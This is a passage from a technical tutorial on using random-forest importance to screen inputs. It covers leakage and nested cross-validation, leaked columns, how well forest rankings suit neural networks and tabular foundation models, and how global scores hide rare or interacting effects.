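Two recent studies measured the inflation on ordinary data. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added between 150 and 300 noise columns to each of eight data sets and kept at most 25 inputs, chosen with a simple statistical test instead of a forest. Selecting the inputs before the split raised the apparent AUC by 0.019 on average, and by about 0.05 on the two worst-affected data sets. The inflation was about 0.025 when the later model was logistic regression or a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar cases, but only 0.007 for random forests, which can ignore many useless inputs. Sharma did not test neural networks.

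*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 data sets, with a median of about 1,900 cases and 18 inputs. At that width, selecting inputs outside the folds made a negligible difference. On 49 data sets with more than one input for every ten cases, it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average. Analysts tend to screen much wider tables than these. For example, the Ehlers–Danlos study had about 310 genetic variants per person, which makes chance matches far more likely. Roth also found that picking the best of several model configurations by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. Choosing a cut-off by its test error is the same kind of mistake.

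The remedy is nested cross-validation, which treats the screen as part of the model:

1. Divide the cases into, say, five folds. Keep records from the same patient in one fold, and if the model will predict the future, test on later cases than it trains on.
2. Set one fold aside.
3. On the other four, train the forest, rank the inputs and choose the cut-off, using a second, inner cross-validation to compare cut-offs. Then train the later model on the selected inputs.
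4. Measure the later model's error on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other folds and average the errors.
6. Run step 3 once more on all the cases to get the final list and the final model.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026) follows the same order, selecting inputs inside each outer training part before tuning the model. It cites earlier experiments in which skipping the outer loop caused the most inflation when there were a few hundred cases or fewer.

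Five folds can produce five different shortlists, so the average error describes the whole procedure rather than any one shortlist. Out-of-bag error cannot replace the outer folds. If the analyst screens the whole table and then trains a new forest on the shortlist, each tree's out-of-bag cases were already used to choose the inputs.

A simple way to check the code is to shuffle the outcome column and rerun everything, including the screen. The accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays high, *Model validation in machine learning* advises checking both the procedure and the shuffling.

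### When a high score reveals a leaked input

Nested cross-validation cannot detect an input that contains the answer. Such an input predicts the outcome equally well in every fold, gets a very high importance score and passes any cut-off. It fails only in real use, when its value is not yet available.

*Tabular Modeling Deep Dive* describes a competition to predict which of a university's research grant applications would succeed. A random forest built by Jeremy Howard, one of the textbook's authors, was right more than 95% of the time. The most important inputs were identifier columns that seemed meaningless, and the date was also highly predictive. Nearly all the applications dated on a Sunday had succeeded, as had many dated 1 January.

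The university's record-keeping explained this. Staff filled in much of the information only after an application succeeded, so a blank identifier almost always meant a rejection. The university often processed successful applications in batches at the end of the week or the year, and the date in the table was the processing date. Neither piece of information existed when an application arrived. Screening by importance would have kept exactly these columns and might have discarded legitimate inputs that seemed weak by comparison.

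The chapter describes another case, from a paper by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich. IBM wanted to identify likely customers from the words on companies' websites, but had collected the pages after some of them had become customers. The word "Websphere", the name of an IBM product, therefore appeared on the sites of companies that had bought it.

The top of a ranking thus needs as much scrutiny as the part near the cut-off. For each of the highest-scoring inputs, the analyst should find out who records the value and when, and whether it can change after the outcome is known. The analyst should check missing values in the same way, because a blank can reveal the outcome as easily as a number can. After removing a leaked input, the analyst should retrain the forest and rank the inputs again, since the leaked column may have lowered the importance scores of several legitimate ones.

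## Whether a forest's ranking suits a neural network

Screening uses a forest as a substitute for the model the analyst wants to use. Nested cross-validation measures how well that model predicts from the forest's shortlist, but not whether it would predict better from another shortlist or from all the inputs. If the model is a neural network, the forest's shortlist may not suit it well, because trees and networks learn different kinds of pattern.

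### Steps and smooth combinations

Because a tree splits on one input at a time, its prediction moves in steps as an input rises. Averaging many trees makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them. A standard network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) combines the inputs from the start, and training tends to make its predictions change gradually as an input rises.

A network can therefore use some inputs that a forest can hardly use. Suppose a cooler's efficiency depends only on the temperature drop between its inlet and outlet. The inlet temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the drop varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The inlet temperature alone gives no information about the drop, and the outlet temperature explains about 1% of its variation. Early splits on either column therefore seem almost useless, and a tree needs many splits on both to approximate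 the difference. A network can compute the difference in one unit with weights of 1 and −1. A forest screen might discard both columns unless the analyst adds the difference as a separate column before ranking.

A forest can also overrate an input's value to a network. If a machine fails mainly in a few narrow bands of temperature, a tree can isolate each band with two splits, while a network may smooth over them. Temperature would then get a high forest score but add little to the network. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) looked for such irregular patterns in real data by replacing each training outcome with a weighted average over similar cases. Slight smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of tree-based models but barely affected networks, which suggests the trees had been using irregular patterns the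 networks missed. The researchers add that careful tuning may let networks learn these patterns too.

Networks may nevertheless gain more from a screen than trees do. Suppose an analyst replaces the columns x1 and x2 with (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2, a change called a rotation. The table contains the same information, and a standard network learns from it equally well because its first layer of weights can undo the mixing. But a method that treats all such mixtures alike isn't built to treat each original column as a separate quantity that may be entirely irrelevant. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of training cases such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. When they randomly rotated their own tables, a ResNet (an MLP with shortcut connections between layers) kept its accuracy, while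 the tree-based models fell behind the networks.

### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

The first two studies predate the current generation of tabular networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Grinsztajn and colleagues compared trees and networks on 45 data sets, with at most 10,000 training cases in the main experiments. For classification with numerical inputs, they ranked the inputs by random-forest importance and removed them in order, starting with the least important.

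Removing up to half of the inputs did little to reduce the accuracy of boosted trees, a model in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees that used only the removed half predicted rather poorly, so most of those inputs were uninformative, not just duplicates of the ones kept. Removing inputs also narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the tree-based models, while adding columns of random numbers widened it.

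Removing many inputs also removes useful ones, which can make the trees worse and so narrow the gap between them and the network without improving the network. The experiment didn't compare the forest's ranking with any other, so it can't show that this ranking suited the network especially well. It also excluded tables with more than one input per ten cases, which are the ones analysts most often screen.

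Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, tested more directly whether a forest's ranking suits a neural network. They added one of three kinds of extra input to 12 real data sets: random noise, noisy copies of original inputs, or products of two original inputs, which they call second-order inputs. Each selection method ranked all the inputs and kept as many as the original data set had. The researchers then trained a network on the selected inputs and compared it with a network trained on all of them, tuning the settings each time and averaging over ten random starts.

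The later models were an MLP and the FT-Transformer, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers and learns how much weight to give each input. The table shows each method's average rank among nine or ten options over the 12 data sets, where lower is better. The F-test scores each input separately, by how much its average differs between classes or, for a numerical outcome, by how closely the relationship fits a straight line. XGBoost is a program for boosted trees.

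| Later network | Extra inputs, as a share of the table | No screen | F-test | Forest | XGBoost | Deep Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 50% noise | 8.08 | 2.66 | 2.91 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| MLP | 75% noise | 7.41 | 2.50 | 2.91 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| MLP | 50% noisy copies | 8.00 | 7.33 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| MLP | 75% noisy copies | 7.58 | 7.50 | 4.92 | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| MLP | 50% products | 4.50 | 6.58 | 3.25 | 3.83 | 2.67 |
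| MLP | 75% products | 4.92 | 7.25 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 2.17 |
| FT-Transformer | 50% noise | 6.58 | 2.83 | 1.75 | 1.91 | 3.66 |
| FT-Transformer | 50% noisy copies | 6.08 | 6.17 | 3.42 | 2.42 | 2.67 |
| FT-Transformer | 50% products | 4.08 | 6.25 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 2.41 |

When half of the inputs were pure noise, screening with the forest clearly helped the MLP. On a gesture data set, for example, it raised accuracy from 46.6% to 59.4%. But noise is the easiest input to remove, and the rankings from different methods agreed most closely in this test.

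When products made up 75% of the table, the forest screen was no better for the MLP than keeping every column. It helped on seven data sets and hurt on five, but the largest losses were much bigger than the largest gains. On the Helena data, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 33.9%, and on a house-price data set, error rose from 0.542 to 0.615. The largest gains in accuracy were about one percentage point.

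One possible explanation is that products suit trees, because a single split on a product can capture a pattern that would take many splits on the two original inputs. Products can therefore outrank the originals and keep them off the shortlist. The MLP could have learned some of those products itself, but it can't easily recover the originals from them. The study didn't test this explanation.

### Selecting with the network itself

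Deep Lasso, the method that Cherepanova and colleagues propose, uses a network to rank the inputs. It builds on the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and so drives many of them to zero. A deep network has no single weight for each input, so Deep Lasso penalises the network's sensitivity to the input instead. Training minimises

α · L + (1 − α) · Σ_j √(Σ_i g_ij²)

where L is the network's loss, its measure of error on the training cases. The number g_ij says how fast the loss changes when input j changes slightly for case i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and the penalty. If the values of g for one input are 0.3, 0 and −0.4 in a table of three cases, the input adds √(0.09 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the sum. The penalty encourages the network to become insensitive to whole columns. After training, the importance of input j is its term in the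 sum, √(Σ_i g_ij²).

Deep Lasso did best on the harder tests. When 75% of the inputs were products, its average rank for the MLP was 2.17, against 5.08 for the forest. This suggests that a network can detect useful inputs that a forest ranking misses. But with noise inputs and the FT-Transformer, the forest did better, with an average rank of 1.75 against 3.66 for Deep Lasso. XGBoost, which also uses trees, nearly equalled Deep Lasso in several tests, so the use of trees alone can't explain the forest ranking's weakness.

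Deep Lasso also saves less work than a forest screen, because the analyst has to train and tune a network on all the columns before discarding any. For a table with tens of thousands of columns, a sensible compromise is to remove only the lowest-ranked columns with a forest and then use the network to select from the rest, although the forest can still discard inputs that only the network could have used.

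### The 2026 benchmark of 15 methods

*SelectArena* is a much broader test, comparing 15 selection methods, including random selection, on 71 real data sets with between ten and 22,215 inputs. Each method produced shortlists of five lengths for every data set. For data sets with up to 100 inputs, the shortlists ranged from one-sixth to five-sixths of the inputs. For data sets with more inputs, they covered a much smaller share, for example from 5 to about 1,600 of the 7,071 genes in a leukaemia data set.

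Each shortlist then went to five models: a linear model, a random forest, the boosted-tree program LightGBM, an MLP called RealMLP, and TabICLv2. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on many other tables. It takes the new training table as part of its input and predicts without further training. With three random seeds, the comparison took 79,875 runs.

| | Forest importance | F-test | Random selection |
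|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating for accuracy | 1306 | 1227 | 1000 |
| Average reduction in error compared with random selection | 26.2% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Seconds to rank 1,000 inputs | 45 | 0.8 | under 0.01 |
| Stability | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Original inputs on the shortlist, one-third of the table noise | 77% | 92% | 68% |
| Original inputs on the shortlist, half of the table noise | 67% | 85% | 50% |

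Forest importance had the highest accuracy of all 15 methods. An Elo rating summarises how often one method beats another on the same data set, shortlist length and later model. The forest's lead over random selection corresponds to winning about 85% of the time. Its 79-point lead over the F-test corresponds to about 61% and was not statistically significant. The forest was significantly better than only five methods, including random selection and one that did even worse.

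The results suggest that a forest ranking can also suit models that aren't tree-based. The forest's shortlists improved most on random selection when the later model was TabICLv2, more than with another forest or LightGBM. The lasso did best with the linear model, as one might expect, but only by half a percentage point. A good shortlist mattered more than matching the selection method to the later model. For any one method, the improvement varied by at most 5.4 percentage points across later models, but with TabICLv2 it varied by 15.8 points across methods.

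The benchmark doesn't show whether using the network itself to select inputs would give better ones. It didn't include Deep Lasso, and the methods that search for inputs by repeatedly refitting a model used LightGBM rather than a network. These searches were slow and did poorly, partly because of a one-hour limit. One ran out of time in 47% of its runs, and the benchmark then filled the rest of the shortlist at random.

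### Less stable shortlists with more noise

The forest had an advantage in accuracy, but its shortlists were less consistent. To measure stability, *SelectArena* drew 25 samples of the cases with replacement and compared the inputs selected from each. A score of 1 means identical shortlists, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The forest scored 0.54, which counts as intermediate to good, while the F-test scored 0.68. Most methods became less stable in tables with few cases per input, where the F-test was the most stable.

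In the noise test, the researchers added columns of random numbers to the original table and measured what share of each shortlist was noise. When one-third of the columns were noise, the forest's shortlist was 23% noise on average, compared with 8% for the F-test. Random selection would give about 32%, so the forest's result was closer to random selection than to the F-test.

The bias towards inputs with many values probably explains part of this result, because every added noise column had a different number for each case, while many real columns contain only a few categories. The test also counts every original input as correct, even a useless one. If a noise column replaces a useless original, the forest's score falls, but the later model may predict just as well. This helps explain how the forest could be the most accurate method and still select so many noise columns.

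An analyst who only wants accurate predictions can reasonably choose the forest. The F-test has an advantage for someone who will read the shortlist as a set of findings, but it can miss inputs that matter. It would give low scores to both switches in the earlier lamp example, and to an input with equally strong effects at very high and very low values. Adding the F-test to the forest takes less than an extra second per 1,000 inputs, and inputs that rank high in only one of the two deserve a closer look.

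SelectArena's baseline is random selection of the same number of inputs. A 26.2% reduction in error therefore shows that the forest chose better than chance, but not that the later model predicted better than it would have with all the inputs. An analyst who could keep every input needs a comparison with the full set.

### Whether current networks need a screen

Tabular foundation models have weakened the case for screening small tables. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of the TabPFN and TabICL models on 13 data sets with 4 to 41 inputs and about 750 to 1,540 cases. They compared the original inputs with 26 altered versions. Four of these reduced the number of inputs by dropping columns that vary little, dropping highly correlated columns, selecting columns by their association with the outcome, or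 replacing the columns with a few combinations of them.

These four methods had a median effect of zero on the newest models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, in classification. In regression they raised the error by a median of 0.93% for TabPFN-3 and 0.83% for TabICLv2, and none of the 20 combinations of data set and method helped either model. But on a data set about aircraft wing noise with only five inputs, choosing inputs by their association with the outcome almost doubled TabPFN-3's error, from 1.01 to 1.99. The alterations tested did not include a forest ranking. The data sets were also small and carefully prepared, with little to discard, so the results don't carry over to tables with hundreds of doubtful columns.

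Noise alone may not be a problem for such models either. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN artificial tables with 1,500 training cases and two informative inputs, and added random columns to raise the total number of inputs from 4 to 512. The model's AUC stayed high and stable. It also stayed high when up to 128 of the 512 inputs were curved functions of the two informative ones. These results may not apply to the many real tables that have dozens of weak inputs, because two strong inputs are easy to find.

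Very wide tables are still difficult. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that benchmarks support the model's accuracy on tables of up to a million cases with 200 inputs, 100,000 cases with 2,000 inputs, or 1,000 cases with 20,000 inputs. The model may work on larger tables, but they are outside the tested range, as the Ehlers–Danlos study's 35,923 genetic variants would be. For a table that wide, the analyst or the software may have to reduce the number of inputs.

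TabPFN-3 contains its own tree-based screen. The model averages several predictions, each of which may use a different subset of the inputs. For tables of up to 100,000 cases, the software rotates through the inputs so that each appears in at least one subset. For larger tables, it trains a small tree model on a sample of the cases and chooses inputs by their Gini importance. Prior Labs thus considers a tree ranking suitable for a leading neural network, at least on large tables. An analyst who runs a forest screen first may therefore be screening twice with a similar score, and the second screen can repeat the biases of the first.

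Some evidence suggests that a network's own ranking would look much like a forest's. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025), a version of TabPFN with further training for tables with very many columns, ranks inputs by how much attention the network gives them. On artificial data with known useful inputs, this ranking identified them about as reliably as forest impurity importance did. Inputs that a forest and a network rank differently may still matter, and artificial data may contain fewer of them than real data.

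In *PACE*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained network differently. Its first layers turn each column into 128 new columns without using the outcome, and a conventional score then measures how strongly these relate to the outcome. In a simulated task with four useful inputs that act non-linearly, a ranking by ordinary correlation typically had to keep 2,179 inputs to include all four. After the transformation, it had to keep only the top four. Ordinary correlation is a weak baseline for such a task, though, and a score that also detects curved relationships needed only six inputs without the network. PACE examines one input at a time, and Qin and colleagues prove that the transformation can't create a link between an input and the outcome where none existed. Like the F-test, it would therefore miss inputs that matter only in combination, such as the two switches of the lamp.

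For tables with a few dozen inputs, it is now sensible to start by giving all of them to a tabular foundation model. Screening is worthwhile only if it improves on that result or brings a useful saving. A forest screen is easier to justify when there are thousands of columns, when measurements are expensive, or when the later model is an ordinary MLP.

### Why good accuracy doesn't prove the ranking right

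Even if a network predicts well from the shortlist, the forest may not have found the right inputs. Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, trained models, mainly random forests, on small random subsets of the inputs in 30 data sets, most of them measurements of gene activity in cancer. They drew 20 random subsets of each size and compared the average result with the result from using all the inputs.

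They report that random subsets matched the full table on 28 of the 30 data sets, but they define a match generously. The subsets equalled or exceeded the full table's AUC on 15 data sets, came within 2% on six, and within about 5% on the other seven. Some results are still striking. A forest trained on 200 random columns out of about 54,700 in one lung-cancer data set classified the patients in another about as well as a forest trained on every column.

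Redundancy can explain this. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 genes differ in activity between two types of cancer. A random set of 50 genes contains five of these on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Any such set can support a fairly good model, even though two sets may have no genes in common. If an analyst had used a forest to pick one of these sets, the later model's accuracy would have seemed to confirm the choice.

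Where information is scarce, random selection fails. The study's summary table gives Madelon, with its 20 informative inputs out of 500, as one of the two exceptions. A random set of five inputs misses all 20 about 81% of the time. (The text of the paper names a data set on drug activity instead, which the table lists as a match.)

Neekhra and colleagues go too far when they conclude that any arbitrary set of inputs is as good as any other. Their own comparison with published gene lists shows that selection did help when the number of inputs was the same:

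| Data | Number of inputs | Accuracy with published selection | Accuracy with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 types of cancer | 50 | 95.6% | 87.2% |
| Leukaemia, first list | 35 | 86% | 79% |
| Leukaemia, second list | 51 | 98.6% | 86% |
| Lung cancer | 5 | 67.9% | 58.6% |

Random selection matched the published lists mainly when the researchers used more inputs or combined several models with different random subsets. The lists therefore concentrated useful information in few inputs, which matters if each measurement costs money. But such a list may not include the genes that drive the disease, or even the best genes for prediction.

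An analyst can separate these possibilities by training the same network, with equal effort on tuning, on four versions of the table inside the outer folds:

1. all the inputs;
2. the forest's shortlist;
3. at least 20 random shortlists of the same length;
4. a shortlist of the same length from another method, such as the F-test or Deep Lasso.

If the network is more accurate with the forest's shortlist than with the full table, the screen has improved its accuracy. If the shortlist only matches the full table but beats nearly all the random shortlists, the ranking has still made a smaller table possible without lowering average accuracy, although there can be large errors in a few cases that don't show up in the average. If the random shortlists do as well as the forest's, the network's accuracy is no reason to prefer the forest's inputs to the ones it discarded. If the fourth version is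 clearly more accurate, the forest's shortlist probably lacks information that the network can use.

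## How a low overall score can hide a large effect in a few cases

A shortlist of inputs can preserve a model's average accuracy and still cause large errors in a few cases, because a global importance score combines how strongly an input affects the outcome with how many cases it affects. An input that slightly affects everyone's outcome can get the same score as one that greatly affects the outcome for one person in a thousand.

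### The size of an effect and the number of cases

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a numerical outcome. For every patient, input X raises or lowers the outcome by 1. One patient in a thousand also has a rare condition G, and for these patients a second input Z, such as whether they take a certain drug, raises or lowers the outcome by 2. In symbols,

outcome = X + 2 · Z · G

where G is 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for everyone else, and X and Z are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

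Among patients with the condition, X contributes a variance of 1 and Z contributes 2² = 4, so Z explains 4/5, or 80%, of the variation. Over the whole table, X contributes 1 but Z contributes only 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, so Z explains 0.004 / 1.004, or about 0.4%, of the variation. A cut-off of 0.005, like the one in the auction-price example, removes Z.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If an input's effect is a times as large as that of X but occurs in only a fraction p of the cases, its variance over the whole table is p · a², and its share of the total is

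p · a² / (1 + p · a²)

Very different inputs can have the same share:

| Fraction of cases with the effect, p | Size of the effect, a | Variation explained among those cases | Variation explained overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.063 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.63 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 80% | 0.4% |

Without Z, a model's best prediction is X for everyone. This prediction is exactly right for 99.9% of patients, and its average squared error is only 0.004. For patients with the condition, however, it is always off by 2 and has the wrong sign half the time.

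Other global scores have the same problem. Shuffling X raises the squared error of a perfect model by 2 on average, and shuffling Z raises it by 0.008. Dropping X and retraining raises the error by 1, and doing the same with Z raises it by 0.004. By either measure, Z is 0.4% as important as X.

### Why a forest may never find the group

A forest's impurity score for Z may be even lower than 0.4%, because Z shares the credit with G. As with the lamp's two switches, the input a tree splits on second gets nearly all the credit, so Z gets about 0.2% when both orders are equally common.

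Many trees may not make these splits. A tree picks the best single split, and splitting on G alone gains nothing because the average outcome is zero both with and without the condition. Splitting on Z alone explains only 0.0004% of the variation. In a table of 10,000 patients, a useless column with two values explains about 0.01% by chance, 25 times as much. The average chance gain shrinks to the size of the real gain from Z only at about 250,000 patients.

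Z becomes somewhat easier to find after a tree splits on X, because this example contains no other noise. But each half of the 10,000 patients then includes only about five with the condition, and about one in 16 useless two-valued columns will match the outcomes of those five as well as Z does. Real outcomes also contain noise that no split removes, which makes Z even harder to find.

In the extreme case, splitting on either input alone gains nothing, as with the lamp's switches or an outcome that is positive exactly when two coin flips differ. After a split on one coin, a split on the other would sort the outcomes perfectly, but a tree with hundreds of other columns to choose from may never make that first split.

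Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove how unlikely this is. They consider n cases and d inputs, all of them independent coin flips, and follow the path that one case takes down a tree. The chance that any split on this path uses either of the two relevant coins is at most

2 · (log₂ n + 2) / (d − 1)

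This is because each split roughly halves the number of cases, n, so a path can have only about log₂ n splits, each using an input chosen almost at random. With 1,000 cases and 900 inputs, the limit is 2.7%. It would take about 10^67 cases for the limit to reach 50%. Averaging many such trees doesn't help, and the result holds even if the outcomes contain no noise.

A neural network can do much better on this task. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Glasgow that a two-layer network can learn the coin-flip outcome from a number of cases roughly proportional to the number of inputs. A forest screen could therefore discard inputs that the network needs, as in the earlier cooler example. These proofs concern idealised data, but they show that the forest is weak because it chooses one split at a time, not because the table lacks information.

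Forests detect interactions far better when one of the interacting inputs also has an effect of its own. If the outcome depends partly on the first coin alone, splitting on that coin improves the tree's predictions, and the tree can then find the second. For most outcomes of this kind, the number of cases a tree needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The first coin's own effect must not be too weak, however, because halving it can quadruple the minimum number of cases.

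### Tests on simulated data

In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of prediction accuracy by comparing random forests with interaction forests, which can use two inputs in a single split. They generated training sets of 500 cases and tuned each method by cross-validation. The table shows the average squared error on new cases, excluding the noise that no method can predict.

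| How the inputs affect the outcome | Inputs | Random forest | Interaction forest | Predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two only jointly, four separately | 6 | 0.510 | 0.154 | 1.027 |
| Three almost only jointly | 4 | 0.311 | 0.170 | 2.137 |
| Three almost only jointly | 30 | 1.338 | 0.325 | 2.163 |
| Three both jointly and separately | 30 | 0.677 | 0.623 | 8.062 |

In the first row, the joint effect makes up about two-thirds of the predictable variation, and the random forest missed much of it. Even with a million cases, the random forest had a larger error than the interaction forest had with 5,000. Considering fewer inputs at each split did not solve the problem either. In the last row, where the interacting inputs also had separate effects, the random forest did almost as well as the interaction forest.

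Geneticists had already tested whether importance scores, which Blum and colleagues did not study, can find interacting inputs. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (Winham, Colby and colleagues, 2012) used simulated data sets, each with 1,000 people and 10 to 1,000 genetic variants. In one series of tests, two variants together explained about 1% of the variation in a disease, and the researchers counted a variant as found if it ranked among the top two. When neither variant had an effect of its own, the forests almost never found them in data sets with 100 or more variants. When only one did, the forests usually found it but were much less likely to find the other.

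In the tests without separate effects, the forests' predictions were about as accurate as coin flips. Winham and colleagues therefore advise against screening with a forest that predicts poorly. Checking the forest's accuracy is useful when the missed interaction affects everyone, but it would not reveal the problem in the rare-condition example, where a forest that has completely missed Z predicts almost perfectly on average.

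Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, distinguish capturing an interaction from detecting it, which others had often confused. A forest captures an interaction if it ranks the inputs involved highly, and detects it if it also shows that these inputs work together. A screen only needs to capture interactions, since the later model can learn how the inputs combine.

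The simulations used 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants, of which two interacted, five had separate effects and 93 were noise. The 800 scenarios differed in the strength of the effects, how common the variants were and other settings, and each was repeated 100 times. With moderate effects and equally common variants, impurity importance nearly always placed the interacting pair in the top seven. Permutation importance usually did worse. When the five other variants had stronger effects, impurity importance usually ranked the pair below them but above the noise. With about 2,500 variants instead of 100, both scores often missed the pair.

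Detection was poor throughout. Wright and colleagues also tested three scores designed for pairs of inputs. These often ranked two variants higher when the variants had only separate effects than when they had only a joint effect, so a high score for a pair is weak evidence of an interaction.

The test of single inputs was easier than it seems, so its results are less encouraging for screening than they look. In the scenario called "interaction only", a person's risk rose only if both variants were present. In one version, the risk was 35% for anyone who lacked at least one of the variants and 72% for people with two copies of both. Averaged over the second variant, the risk was 35% with no copies of the first variant, about 42% with one copy and 50% with two. Each variant therefore predicted the disease on its own, and a tree could gain from splitting on it.

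Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. They show that a rule requiring both of two inputs is mathematically the same as the coin-flip pattern plus a separate effect for each input. When they recalculated the effects in the different scenarios, the interactions were equally strong and only the separate effects differed. They conclude, more optimistically than Wright and colleagues, that forests do recover interactions, and do so best when the inputs also have strong separate effects. This is good news for most screening, because many real interactions probably come with separate effects, but it offers no reassurance about inputs that lack them.

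In the simulations, common variants also ranked higher than rare ones, although this may be partly due to the bias towards common variants that Nembrini and colleagues found in impurity scores. Wright and colleagues note that a rare combination of variants accounts for few cases of a disease, so it is hard to detect even if its effect is large.

### Importance that depends on context

A global score can also be low because the data don't record which group a case belongs to. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three inputs and a context, such as a patient's sex, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If X1 is 0, the outcome is always 2. If X1 is 1, the outcome equals X2 in one context and X3 in the other. The table shows the importance scores, in bits of information about the outcome, for a forest with unlimited data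 and completely random splits.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Context 0 only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Context 1 only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

X2 matters in half of the cases, but its overall score is only 0.125, which is lower than half of 0.5 (0.25). The score is lower because the forest doesn't receive the context as an input and so can't identify the cases in which to use X2. Something similar could happen in the hospital example if nobody has tested the patients for the rare condition. The forest then can't separate patients who have it from the others, and Z explains only 0.0004% of the variation.

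Sutera and colleagues also looked for such differences in data on 132 patients whose cancer had spread, using 16 inputs to predict which of 22 sites it had started from. Tumour tissue type had an importance of 0.35 for all patients, but 0.40 for men and 0.14 for women. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the sex column 1,000 times and recalculated a score that compares each group with the whole table. Four inputs, including tissue type, showed differences that were significant at the 5% level for one sex or the other. With 32 comparisons, one or two would probably reach that level by chance, so some of the four may be false alarms. The researchers say the findings still need biological checks.

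### Scores for single cases

Local importance scores the inputs separately for each case, so averaging across cases doesn't hide a large effect in one of them. The most common local scores are SHAP values, which use Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for dividing a shared reward among players. Here the reward is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. The calculation reveals the case's input values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in the expected prediction. This change can depend on the order, so each input's score is its average change over all possible orders.

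For a patient with the rare condition whose X and Z are both +1, a model that has learned the formula perfectly predicts 3, while its average prediction is 0. Revealing X always adds 1. If G is revealed before Z, G adds nothing and Z then adds 2. If Z is revealed before G, Z adds only 0.002, because the condition is rare and G is still unknown, and G then adds 1.998. Averaging the two orders gives G a score of 0.999 and Z a score of 1.001, so Z is about as important as X for this patient.

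For a patient without the condition, the score of Z is only 0.001 in size. The average size of Z's scores over all patients is 0.002, compared with 1 for X. Analysts often rank inputs by this average, which gives even less weight to rare, large effects because it equals p · a instead of p · a². The four inputs in the first table of this section all explain 0.4% of the variation, but their average SHAP values would be 0.063, 0.02, 0.006 and 0.002.

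In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a pattern of this kind in real medical data. They used an American health survey from the early 1970s that recorded 79 inputs for 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992. They trained a model to predict the risk of death and calculated SHAP values for each person. An exact calculation normally has to consider every subset of the inputs, which is impossible with 79, but they had found a much faster method for tree models.

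Lundberg and colleagues then plotted one dot per person for each input, instead of one bar for the average. For many medical tests, most dots lay near zero, but a few lay far to the side of higher risk. These tests had low global importance but greatly affected the predictions for certain people. The rare, large effects always raised the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that an abnormal test result can point to many ways of dying early, while there are few ways to live unusually long. The plots also showed that the same result can matter more for some people than for others. For example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

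The study used boosted trees, not a random forest, so it doesn't show how a forest would have ranked these tests. The SHAP values describe the model's predictions, not the causes of death. A large value means the prediction for that person depended heavily on the test result, but the prediction may have been wrong.

For the same reason, local scores can't reveal an effect that the model hasn't learned. If a forest never separates out the patients with condition G and predicts X for everyone, every SHAP value for Z is zero, even for the patients whose outcome depends mainly on Z. Local scores can still reveal effects that the model has learned but that averaging hides in the global scores.

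### When dropping a rare effect is reasonable

Removing inputs with rare effects isn't always a mistake, because such effects are hard to tell from noise. Suppose only ten patients in a table have a certain condition, and five of them are ill. A column of coin flips has a 2/1,024 probability of matching their diagnoses or the exact opposite. Among 900 such columns, one or two will do so by chance. An input that really determines the outcome in this group would look no better than those columns. An analyst who searches hundreds of small groups will find hundreds of perfect but meaningless matches.

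Dropping an input can also lower the average error even when its effect is real. Suppose an input changes the outcome by a in a small group, and the outcomes also contain noise with variance σ². A model that estimates the effect from m cases adds about σ²/m to the squared error for new members of the group. A model that leaves the input out adds a² instead. Including the input therefore pays only if

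m · a² > σ²

Estimating the effect from ten cases with a noise variance of 1 adds 0.1 to the expected squared error. If the effect is 0.2, leaving the input out adds only 0.04, so dropping it is better. If the effect is 2, leaving it out adds 4, so keeping it is much better. This comparison assumes that the analyst already knows which input and which group to examine. Searching for them among hundreds of columns adds more error, because the search tends to pick effects that look larger than they are by chance.

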